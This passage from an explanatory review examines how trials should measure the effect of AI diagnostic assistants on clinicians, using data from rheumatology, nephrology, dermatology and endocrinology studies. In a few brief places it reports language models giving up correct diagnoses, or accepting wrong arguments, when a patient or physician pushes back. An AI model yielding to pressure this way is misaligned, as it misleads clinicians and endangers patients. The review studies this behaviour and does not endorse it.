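Ping and colleagues also found that the rate varied more from question to question than from model to model. The rerun of Everett's trial fits that pattern, since the physicians' omissions ruined the AI's list on one vignette and had no effect on three others. The same AI could therefore look independent or easily led in a six-vignette trial, depending on which vignettes the researchers chose.

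### Measuring a conversation

In a study with a fixed AI output, every clinician who works on a case receives the same advice, but in iterative review the advice depends partly on what each clinician tells the AI. A sharp question may produce a useful correction, but if a physician firmly states a wrong diagnosis, the AI may agree and supply supporting reasons. Even with the same input, the AI in Everett's trial could give different physicians different diagnoses. The average score therefore reflects both the quality of the AI and the clinicians' skill in using it, and it may not apply to clinicians who would ask different questions.

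Researchers can't remove this variation without removing the dialogue, but they can record it. They need to record more than the final answer, as the invented patient with tearing chest pain shows. Suppose the doctor lists heart attack, aortic dissection and pulmonary embolism, and the AI reads the list and returns it unchanged. The doctor then asks whether the unequal blood pressures matter. The AI moves dissection to the top, and the doctor does the same.

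The results table would show an improvement in top-1 accuracy with AI, even though the transcript would show that the doctor had supplied both the diagnosis and the decisive clue, and that the AI had at most confirmed their importance. If the researchers had also run the AI on the case alone, they might have found that it ranked dissection first. That would mean the doctor's list had kept the AI from ranking the right answer first, and the doctor's question had only undone that effect.

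To make such distinctions, a study needs to record four things for each case:

- the number of turns and the full text of each
- who first named each diagnosis, including whether the AI named it when it read only the case
- how the clinician's and the AI's ranked lists changed, and after which turn
- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and its instructions

A model's setting can matter as much as which company made it. GPT-5 accepted a wrong argument in 45.7% of runs at one setting and about 6% at another, so a report that identifies the model only as "GPT-5" omits a detail that could decide the result.

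*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measures diagnostic accuracy turn by turn, though it studies AI alone. Models play the clinician, talking with a simulated patient who may hold a mistaken belief, and give a ranked list of diagnoses after every turn. In one example, Gemma-3-27B starts with the right diagnosis and within one turn replaces it with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease that doesn't exist. Scoring only the final answer would record an error without showing that the model was right until the patient spoke.

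Repeated measurement is harder with people than with an AI. A physician who has to write a ranked list after every message may become committed to it or think more carefully than usual, and either would change the result. It is easier to collect the AI's list automatically at every turn and ask the clinician for one only at the start and end. An AI-second workflow, such as the one in the PULSE study, includes that starting list by design. In AI-first and concurrent workflows, nobody knows what the clinician would have answered alone, so researchers can't tell which diagnoses the AI changed.

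Conversation logs can't show what would have happened without the conversation, so a study needs a one-shot condition, in which clinicians read one AI analysis and cannot reply. The researchers would generate the analysis from the case alone and give every clinician in both conditions the same text at the start, so the conditions would differ only in the chance to respond. Both would need the same time limit, or the effect of extra time would be counted as a benefit of dialogue.

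Suppose clinicians get 60% of cases right unaided, 70% with the AI's one-shot analysis, and 73% with dialogue. The analysis then adds 10 points and the dialogue another 3. If they instead get 66% right with dialogue, the dialogue has lowered accuracy by 4 points, perhaps because clinicians argued the AI out of correct diagnoses. A comparison with only unaided clinicians would still show a 6-point gain. Everett's trial could not have detected such a loss, because every physician who saw the AI's analysis could also reply to it.

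## How much of the gain comes from looking at the case again?

In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians who reviewed a case again with ordinary search tools improved as much as those who used an AI. If the trial had included only the AI group, the entire improvement would have seemed to come from the AI. In a kidney-disease trial with a stronger model, the AI group improved more than the control group, but the difference was more than a third smaller than the AI group's before-and-after improvement.

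### Why a second answer may be better anyway

A before-and-after study counts any benefit of extra time or rereading the notes as a benefit of the AI. If the rules allow it, the doctor may also look something up between the two answers. If the second round is hours or weeks later, the doctor may have kept thinking about the case. But a doctor who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which can hold accuracy down.

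The measured gain is therefore a sum:

gain with AI = AI's contribution + effect of the second look

To separate the two, researchers need a control group that also answers twice, but without AI. If both groups have the same kind of second look, then

AI's contribution = gain with AI − gain without AI

### The ALLIANCE trial

Phillip Kremer, Johannes Knitza and colleagues released the ALLIANCE trial as a preprint in August 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a European-certified medical device that searches medical sources before its language model answers. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the 82 physicians came from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, and that only about a quarter were rheumatologists. Each worked through three cases from published reports: Cogan syndrome (inflammation of the eyes and inner ear), dermatomyositis (inflammation of the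 muscles and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited cause of repeated fevers). The patient with Cogan syndrome was a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes.

The physicians gave an initial diagnosis for each case. Half of them, chosen at random, then consulted Prof. Valmed, while the other half used conventional tools. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the control group could use anything except a language model, and the reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group they came from. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the scores before and after:

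| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy before using the tools | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy after using the tools | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Gain | 11.1 points | 11.7 points |
| Top-3 accuracy after using the tools | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The AI group gained 11.1 points and the control group gained 11.7, a difference of about −0.6 points. The percentages fit 42 physicians in the AI group and 40 in the control group. If those were the numbers, both groups went from 28 correct first diagnoses to 42, and the 0.6-point difference comes only from dividing the same 14 extra correct diagnoses by slightly different totals. This is consistent with the trial's own analysis, which found an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference.

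Among physicians who used the AI, accuracy rose by half and average confidence rose from 39% to 57%. Confidence also rose in the control group, without which the trial would have looked like a success for the AI. A rise in confidence after using an AI is therefore no better evidence of its value than a before-and-after gain in accuracy.

### What the ALLIANCE result leaves open

The control physicians reread the case and also searched, and they took more than twice as long. Subtracting their gain therefore compares Prof. Valmed with conventional tools rather than with rereading alone. If a third group had only reread the cases and gained 4 points, for example, Prof. Valmed and ordinary searching would each have added about 7 points beyond rereading, and a doctor with no time to search would still benefit from the AI. The trial had no such group, so it is unknown how much of either gain came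 from rereading.

Physicians using Prof. Valmed did save time, reaching about the same top-1 accuracy as the control group 112 seconds sooner per case. If the reported times cover the consultation with the tools, the AI group spent about 14 minutes for each additional correct diagnosis and the control group about 29. Yesil Science worries that doctors may make confident mistakes faster. That's a fair worry, but the control group made about as many mistakes and took longer per case.

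Prof. Valmed was also a weak source of advice on these cases. Its first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time, and its top three included the right one 47.6% of the time (MedPage Today). A stronger model might have added something that searching could not. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 60 other vignettes, and it ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.3% of them. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering system, scored 35.0% and ChatGPT-5 Thinking 26.7%, though no pairwise difference was statistically significant. The older ChatGPT-4o had scored 40.0% on the same vignettes in an earlier test.

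ALLIANCE was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error for the difference in final top-1 accuracy would be about ±12 points, so the results are compatible with an advantage of up to about 10 points for the AI group. Repeated answers from the same physicians probably widen that range. The AI group led by 10 points on top-3 accuracy, which could be due to chance (p = 0.291) or to the system adding diagnoses the physicians had not considered. With only three cases, the result could also have been very different if the system had correctly identified one more of the diseases.

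### Trials with stronger models

In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians in the AI group answered before and after seeing suggestions from GPT-5, which on its own had the right diagnosis in its top three 77.1% of the time. The physicians' top-3 accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, a gain of 32.1 points. A separate control group, which answered once without AI, scored 37.2%, so the gain measured against that group was 20.3 points.

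The two estimates differ because the AI group's first answers were 11.8 points worse than the control group's only answers, although both groups were working without AI at that stage. As in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers. The AI group answered twice but took no longer overall than the control group, which supports this explanation. But the AI group also had less experience, with a median of 10 years against 15, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

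Even the 20.3 points may include some benefit from a second look, because only the AI group had one. Extra time is an unlikely explanation because the total times were similar. For a rough comparison, the control group in ALLIANCE gained 11.7 points from a second look that included searching. A gain of that size would account for a little over half of the 20.3 points. The nephrology result is therefore much better evidence that the AI itself helped, though the cases and physicians were too different for an exact subtraction.

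Several of the ALLIANCE researchers had earlier found an even larger difference among medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomised 68 students to use conventional resources with or without ChatGPT-4o. The students with ChatGPT ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. Again, only the AI group answered twice, and this time it also spent much longer on each case (505 seconds, compared with 287 for the control group).

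Those extra minutes probably helped, but they can hardly explain the results for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. With ChatGPT, 85.3% of students identified it, but none of the 34 control students did, even though they could search the internet. Looking things up without AI worked as well as using the AI in ALLIANCE, but far worse in this case, so researchers can't assume that a second look without AI will help equally in every study.

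The student trial also shows why both groups should record a first answer. Roemer and colleagues report the gap between the AI group's confidence and accuracy before it used ChatGPT, and the figures imply that about 46% of its first diagnoses were correct. The control group, working under the same rules, got 32.4%, so the AI group started about 14 points ahead. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with 34 people in each, one group can easily start out stronger. The AI group's before-and-after gain was about 31 points, smaller than the 45-point difference between the groups. In the nephrology trial, the before-and-after gain was larger than the difference between groups.

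### The same 110 cases, two weeks later

Some researchers put time between a doctor's two diagnoses of each case so that the doctor forgets it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, did this with RareSeek-R1, a model trained to diagnose rare diseases. Nine physicians read 110 hospital records with the diagnoses removed and ranked the possible diseases without references or other tools. Two weeks later, they diagnosed the same patients with access to the model's suggestions and reasoning.

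| Physicians | Top-1 accuracy alone | With RareSeek-R1, two weeks later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junior | 37.6% | 54.5% | 16.9 points |
| 3 mid-level | 47.9% | 59.7% | 11.8 points |
| 3 senior | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 points |

Two weeks is long enough for a doctor to forget many details of 110 records, and perhaps most of the answers. The doctors were also not tired from the first round. A same-day study has neither advantage. The physicians in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave both answers on one day, and average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% for mid-level physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% for senior ones. The researchers barred the physicians from looking anything up between rounds, which removes one alternative explanation, but acknowledge that the physicians may have remembered the cases.

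The two-week interval does not remove the effect of a second attempt. The 110 patients had only 12 diseases, about nine patients per disease, so physicians may have recognised the recurring patterns by the second round. They also could have used the two weeks to read about diseases that had puzzled them, and Yang and colleagues do not report any rule against it. According to the methods section, the physicians "reviewed and revised" their conclusions. If that means they could see their first answers, the interval did little to make the second diagnosis independent of the first.

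One example from the paper shows how hard it is to tell whether the AI or the second look led to a correction. A physician first diagnosed Angelman syndrome, then correctly changed to Prader-Willi syndrome after the AI, RareSeek-R1, pointed out rapid weight gain around the abdomen, weak muscle tone, and no obesity or diabetes in the family. The AI may well have prompted the change, but it drew these clues from the record the physician had already read, so a careful second reading could have led to the same correction.

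The nine physicians gained 12.7 points on average, only one point more than ALLIANCE's control group gained without any AI. A gain of this size is therefore not enough to show that an AI helped. The cases, physicians and rules all differed between the two studies, so the one-point difference can't be taken as RareSeek-R1's contribution. The size of that contribution is unknown because no physician in the RareSeek-R1 study reread the records without the model.

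### Ways to separate the AI from the second look

The most direct remedy is a second look without AI. Yang and colleagues could have included one without asking the physicians for any extra answers. In the second round, each physician would have seen the model's output for a random 55 of the 110 cases and reread the other 55 without it. If, for example, accuracy had risen by 13 points on the cases with AI and by 4 on the others, the AI would have contributed 9 of the 13 points. The physicians would need to follow the same rules on using references for both sets.

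Another remedy is to give each doctor different cases with and without the AI, so that nobody sees a case twice. Each set of cases then has to be done alone by one group of doctors and with the AI by another, or a difference in difficulty will look like an effect of the AI. Suppose doctors working alone get 60% of set A right and 50% of set B, and the AI adds 10 points to either. Doctors who do set A alone and set B with the AI score 60% both times, an apparent gain of zero. Doctors who do set B alone and set A with the AI go from 50% to 70%, an apparent gain of 20 points. Averaging the two gives the correct 10 points.

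In a crossover study, each doctor works under both conditions, and chance decides which comes first. If the cases are the same in both rounds, the study also needs a washout period, a gap long enough for memories of the first round to fade. Suppose unaided doctors get 50% right, the AI adds 8 points, and seeing a case for the second time adds 6:

| Order | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
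| Without AI, then with AI | 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| With AI, then without AI | 56% | 58% | 2 points |
| Average of the two orders | 53% | 61% | 8 points |

The second-look effect raises the score of whichever condition comes second, so it cancels out when the two orders are averaged. A study that always put the AI condition second would report a gain of 14 points. The HeartAgent paper does not give the order of its conditions, so its reported gains could be too high or too low.

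In a crossover trial, doctors who start with the AI may remember its suggestions when they later work alone. If this adds another 4 points to their unaided score, the difference between their aided and unaided scores falls from 2 points to −2, and the average across both groups falls from 8 to 6. Doctors may also learn a general lesson from the AI, such as to check for a disease they used to overlook, and apply it even to new cases. A longer washout can reduce these effects but may not remove them. A trial with separate groups avoids both problems but needs more doctors for the same precision.

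Whatever the design, researchers should either give both conditions the same time or record how long each takes. An equal limit shows whether the AI makes doctors more accurate in the same time, but it can hide how much time the AI saves. If ALLIANCE had stopped everyone at the AI group's 94 seconds, the control physicians would have lost more than half of their searching time, and the AI group might have been more accurate. If it had made everyone use the control group's full 206 seconds, the AI group would have had almost two more minutes to check the system's suggestions.

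## How can useful advice be told from over-reliance?

A clinician who changes an answer on an AI's advice may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. A rise in average accuracy shows only that the corrections outnumbered the new mistakes. To count corrections and new mistakes separately, researchers need three answers for every case: the clinician's first, the AI's and the clinician's final. In a dermatology study that recorded all three, physicians adopted 64% of the AI's corrections but gave up 35% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong.

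### Four kinds of case

The cases fall into four groups, based on the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer: both are right (share b), only the clinician is right (share h), only the AI is right (share a), or neither is right. Working separately, the clinician scores b + h and the AI scores b + a.

When both are right, the clinician has little reason to change, and when neither is right, nobody has proposed the right diagnosis. The result therefore depends mainly on the cases where only one of them is right. If the clinician keeps a right answer against wrong advice with probability s, and adopts a right correction with probability c, then

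final accuracy ≈ b + hs + ac

Subtracting the clinician's own score, and then the AI's, gives

gain over the clinician alone = ac − h(1 − s)

gain over the AI alone = hs − a(1 − c)

The clinician does better with the AI than without it if ac > h(1 − s), that is, if the clinician adopts more right corrections than wrong ones. The clinician with the AI does better than the AI alone if hs > a(1 − c), that is, if the clinician rejects more wrong corrections than right ones.

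| Kind of case | Share of cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | b = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the clinician right | h = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Only the AI right | a = 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.45 = 0.12 |
| Neither right | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.51 |

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.45, the clinician in this example reaches an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.40 alone and 0.57 for the AI. Resisting all wrong advice would add only one percentage point. To outperform the AI, the clinician would have to accept more than two thirds of the AI's valid corrections, rather than 45%.

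The formula fits top-1 accuracy best. When clinicians list three diagnoses, they can add the AI's suggestion without dropping the right answer, so wrong advice does less damage. In iterative review, researchers also need to run the AI on the case alone, because many models abandon a correct diagnosis when a clinician argues against it.

Researchers who study how people use AI call c "relative AI reliance" and s "relative self-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions, and about half used these two rates. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is much less evidence about professionals.

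### Counting all four in dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites passages in support of its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them on diagnosis or treatment. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its citations, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts give this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

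| First answer and CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 (s = 64.6%) |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 (c = 64.3%) |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The formula predicts 614 right answers, six more than the physicians achieved, because six times they dropped a right answer that matched CORA's. CORA alone was right 644 times (87.5%).

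The last group also offers weak evidence that taking a second look did not by itself correct many errors, since none of its 44 answers improved. The study had no control group to test this directly. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, or the wrong advice may have discouraged people from reconsidering.

In total, physicians made 110 corrections and 23 harmful switches. Their average accuracy rose because CORA alone was right 171 times, while the physicians alone were right only 48 times. With such uneven numbers, the average is a poor measure of how well physicians resist bad advice. Even if they had given up all 48 right answers, their accuracy would still have risen, to about 78%. As AI systems improve, a tends to grow and h to shrink, so harmful switches become harder to see in the average. These switches still matter to the patients concerned, and correcting two rash diagnoses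 does not make up for abandoning one correct diagnosis of cancer.

A harmful switch doesn't always reflect poor judgement, though. When either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right 78% of the time. A physician with no idea who was right would do best to switch every time, even though that would mean giving up some right answers. A better test of judgement is whether clinicians follow right advice more often than wrong advice. A clinician who can't tell them apart will follow both equally often, whether that is 20% of the time or 90%. The physicians using CORA followed 64% of its right corrections and 35% of its wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

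### PULSE and its correction rates

The PULSE study, published in March 2026, also recorded first and final answers, but its headline rates are not c and s. Huang and colleagues used 82 cases of uncommon diseases from seven areas of endocrinology. The 17 physicians were one senior specialist, eight junior specialists and eight residents.

| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% | 79.3% |
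| Senior specialist alone | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| Junior specialists alone | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents alone | 23.4% | 30.7% |
| Five junior specialists, AI-second | 47.6–56.1% | 67.1–75.6% |
| Three junior specialists, concurrent | 45.1–59.8% | not given in the text |
| Three residents, concurrent | 48.8–62.2% | 72.0–75.6% |

The senior specialist's lead over PULSE was not statistically significant, but one doctor and 82 cases are too few to show that the two were equally good. Huang and colleagues also conclude that PULSE, unlike the junior specialists, kept its accuracy on the rarest diseases, but the evidence for that contrast is weak. With each step towards rarer diseases, the odds of a correct answer fell by an estimated 31% for the junior specialists and 22% for PULSE. Only the junior specialists' decline was statistically significant, but they supplied several times as many answers,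 which makes a decline easier to detect.

In the AI-second workflow, five junior specialists diagnosed the cases, read PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. Huang and colleagues report "correction rates" of 35.4% to 47.2%. These appear to be shares of all the cases a specialist first got wrong, whereas c counts only the cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. The two figures fit 17 corrections out of 48 and 25 out of 53, and two of the specialists first got 48 and 53 cases wrong. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in only 47 cases, and no whole number of corrections out of 47 or fewer gives 35.4%.

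Since PULSE was also wrong in some of those cases, c must be higher than the correction rate. The paper's other results can be used to estimate how much higher. Each specialist in this group ended up wrong in at most 10 of the cases that PULSE got right, and right in at most 3 of the 35 that it got wrong. The specialist with 17 corrections must therefore have made at least 14 of them in cases where PULSE was right, and rejected at most 10 other correct suggestions, so c is at least 58%. For the specialist with 25 corrections, the same reasoning gives at least 69%.

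Huang and colleagues plot the "misleading rates", the share of right first answers that each specialist changed to wrong ones, but do not give the numbers in the text. The specialist with 25 corrections began with 29 right answers, so keeping them all would have meant finishing with 54. Nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have changed at least 8 of the 29 (28%) to wrong answers. By the same calculation, the specialist with 17 corrections must have changed at least 5 of 34 (15%). These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that physicians "rarely switched from correct to incorrect diagnoses when the agent erred".

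The misleading rate also understates the problem, because its denominator includes right answers that PULSE agreed with, which a physician has little reason to change. If all 8 right answers that the first specialist lost were in cases where PULSE was wrong, and the specialist kept at most 3 other right answers in such cases, then s was no higher than 27%. That specialist would have sided with PULSE in most disagreements, whether or not PULSE was right.

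Some physicians in the concurrent workflow scored higher than PULSE, whereas all five AI-second specialists scored lower. The concurrent physicians also depended less on PULSE being right. The correlation between PULSE being right on a case and the physician being right was 0.72 to 0.88 for the AI-second group, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the concurrent specialists and 0.39 to 0.75 for the residents. Concurrent users were right in 3 to 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong, but wrong in 6 to 20 of the cases that it got right.

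Huang and colleagues suggest that concurrent use preserves independent judgement, but different people worked in the two groups, and the AI-second group included no residents. The unaided averages appear to come from five specialists and five residents who were not in the concurrent group, so we don't know how the concurrent users would have scored alone. The suggestion also conflicts with work described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which physicians, like the veterinary radiologists, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign similar physicians to each workflow.

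### Why agreement is not over-reliance

A high rate of agreement with an AI can simply mean that both are usually right. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, a perfect diagnostician will agree with it 90% of the time. The share of answers that people change after advice doesn't distinguish useful advice from over-reliance either, because it counts both corrections and new mistakes.

Even when a doctor and an AI agree on a wrong answer, the doctor may not have over-relied on the AI. Suppose the doctor treating the invented patient with tearing chest pain first diagnoses a heart attack, and the AI then suggests the same. The doctor would have given that wrong answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method that counts this as over-reliance and a newer one that excludes such cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the newer method, on the grounds that reliance can't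 be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. The AI may still have done harm by making the doctor more confident and less likely to reconsider, but detecting that requires a comparison with doctors who did not see the advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only about half. When the main suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the physician still gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%).

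Without the hidden suggestions as a comparison, all 29 matches might have looked like over-reliance. At the match rate seen when suggestions were hidden, about 21 of them would have happened anyway, which leaves about 8 that the display may have caused. That estimate is uncertain because the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which includes zero. At least one author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know whether a suggestion had been visible.

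### What planted errors can show

Some researchers deliberately include wrong advice in a study. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

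Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on a reasoning rubric, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

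These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had good advice. If the errors had no effect on those, the difference on the other three was about twice the average, or roughly 37 points for the leading diagnosis. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

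But the trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of right advice. Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of vignettes correctly on their own, accept 60% of correct suggestions when they are wrong, and keep 80% of their right answers when the advice is wrong. Right advice raises their accuracy to 88% (70 + 30 × 0.6), and wrong advice lowers it to 56% (70 × 0.8). Harm from wrong advice then accounts for 14 points of the 32-point difference, and the other 18 points are the benefit of right advice that the second group didn't receive.

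Experienced doctors can also over-rely on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

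Planted errors are a good way to measure s because they produce enough wrong advice to study. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 decisions in which the physician alone was right, so the true value of s in their study could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. But planted errors can't be used to estimate how often AI causes a misdiagnosis in practice, because the damage is h(1 − s) and researchers largely set h when they choose how often the advice is wrong.

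In the CORA study, physicians who would have been right unaided received wrong advice in 6.5% of decisions (h), and they gave up the right answer in 2.3% of decisions. Suppose instead that half of the advice is wrong and physicians would get 70% of cases right unaided, so that h is about 35%. If they gave up right answers for wrong advice at the same rate as in the CORA study (s), they would lose a right answer in about 12% of all cases.

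The value of s may also be different in practice than in a study. Doctors who rarely catch an AI in an error may stop checking it, which would lower s, whereas participants who notice several odd suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, which would raise it. Planted errors may also differ from the model's own. A model tends to fail on hard cases, where the doctor may be wrong too and so have no right answer to abandon, but a researcher can plant an error in an easy case that the doctor would have got right alone.

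### Do explanations and citations help clinicians reject bad advice?

A clinician can check an AI's reasons as well as its diagnosis, so better explanations might raise both c and s. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or to see GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, each range covers advice with right and wrong explanations.

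| Format | GPT-4's own top-1 accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong advice far more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses than when they saw the reasoning. The researchers suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else. But radiologists who saw only one diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the full reasoning. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning seems to have helped only by making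 radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

The formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right. It made four errors in 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the diagnosis alone and seven with the list, so the radiologists who saw reasoning had better advice to follow. The step-by-step group still did best after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, scoring 94.0%, compared with 95.8% for the list group and 89.6% for the diagnosis-alone group. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

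The percentages for following advice are not estimates of c and s either, because the radiologists gave no answer before they saw the advice.

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased AI in an earlier imaging experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

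Citations may even make bad advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues divided the disagreements according to whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Followed CORA when only CORA was right | Followed CORA when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
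| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians who believed the citations supported CORA's answer were much more willing to switch to it, whether it was right or wrong, and they followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians often missed the difference.

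However, the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so finding the answer convincing may have made them more inclined to see support for it, rather than the reverse. To separate the two explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic, or with no passages.

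## Does a clinician with AI do better than the AI alone?

On prepared written cases, a clinician with AI usually does worse than the AI alone if the AI is more accurate than the clinician working alone. For example, a doctor might score 70% alone and 80% with an AI that scores 90% by itself on the same cases. The doctor improves by 10 points with the AI but still scores 10 points below the AI alone. A study that doesn't test the AI alone would show only the improvement.

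Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it "human augmentation" when people with AI beat people alone, and "human–AI synergy" when people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. They argue that most people who talk about the potential of collaboration mean synergy, since without it one could just use whichever of the two is better. Augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

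### From Goh's trial to later ones

The best-known result of this kind came from a secondary analysis. Goh and colleagues designed their trial to compare physicians with and without GPT-4. The model working alone had a median score of 92%, and they called its lead "unexpected".

GPT-4 scored 92% with expert prompting. The researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and ran it three times on each of the six cases. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training, and 16 of the 25 who had GPT-4 had either never used such a tool or used it less than once a month. The model may therefore have given them worse answers than the 92% suggests. Its 16-point lead over unaided physicians is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

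The researchers suggested that training in prompting might help. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first list or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these.

In later trials, physicians gained more from AI but did not reliably outperform the model alone. With the custom GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues built, physicians scored within a few points of the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five patient management cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Bokov and colleagues note that physicians with GPT-4 again did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

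Several studies from earlier sections also scored all three conditions:

| Study and measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median rubric score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean rubric score | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Nephrology trial with GPT-5, top-3 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues, multiple choice | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
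| PULSE, residents and junior specialists, top-1 | 23.4–34.6% | 57.3% | 45.1–62.2% |
| HeartAgent, two cardiologists, top-3 | 65.0% | 59.7% | 73.0% or 77.3% |
| Roemer and colleagues, medical students, top-1 | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

In the first four rows, the AI alone did best. The HeartAgent pair beat the agent, but they had already done so without help. Surprisingly, the medical students did better than the model when they had its help, even though they were far worse than it on their own.

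### What the pooled experiments show

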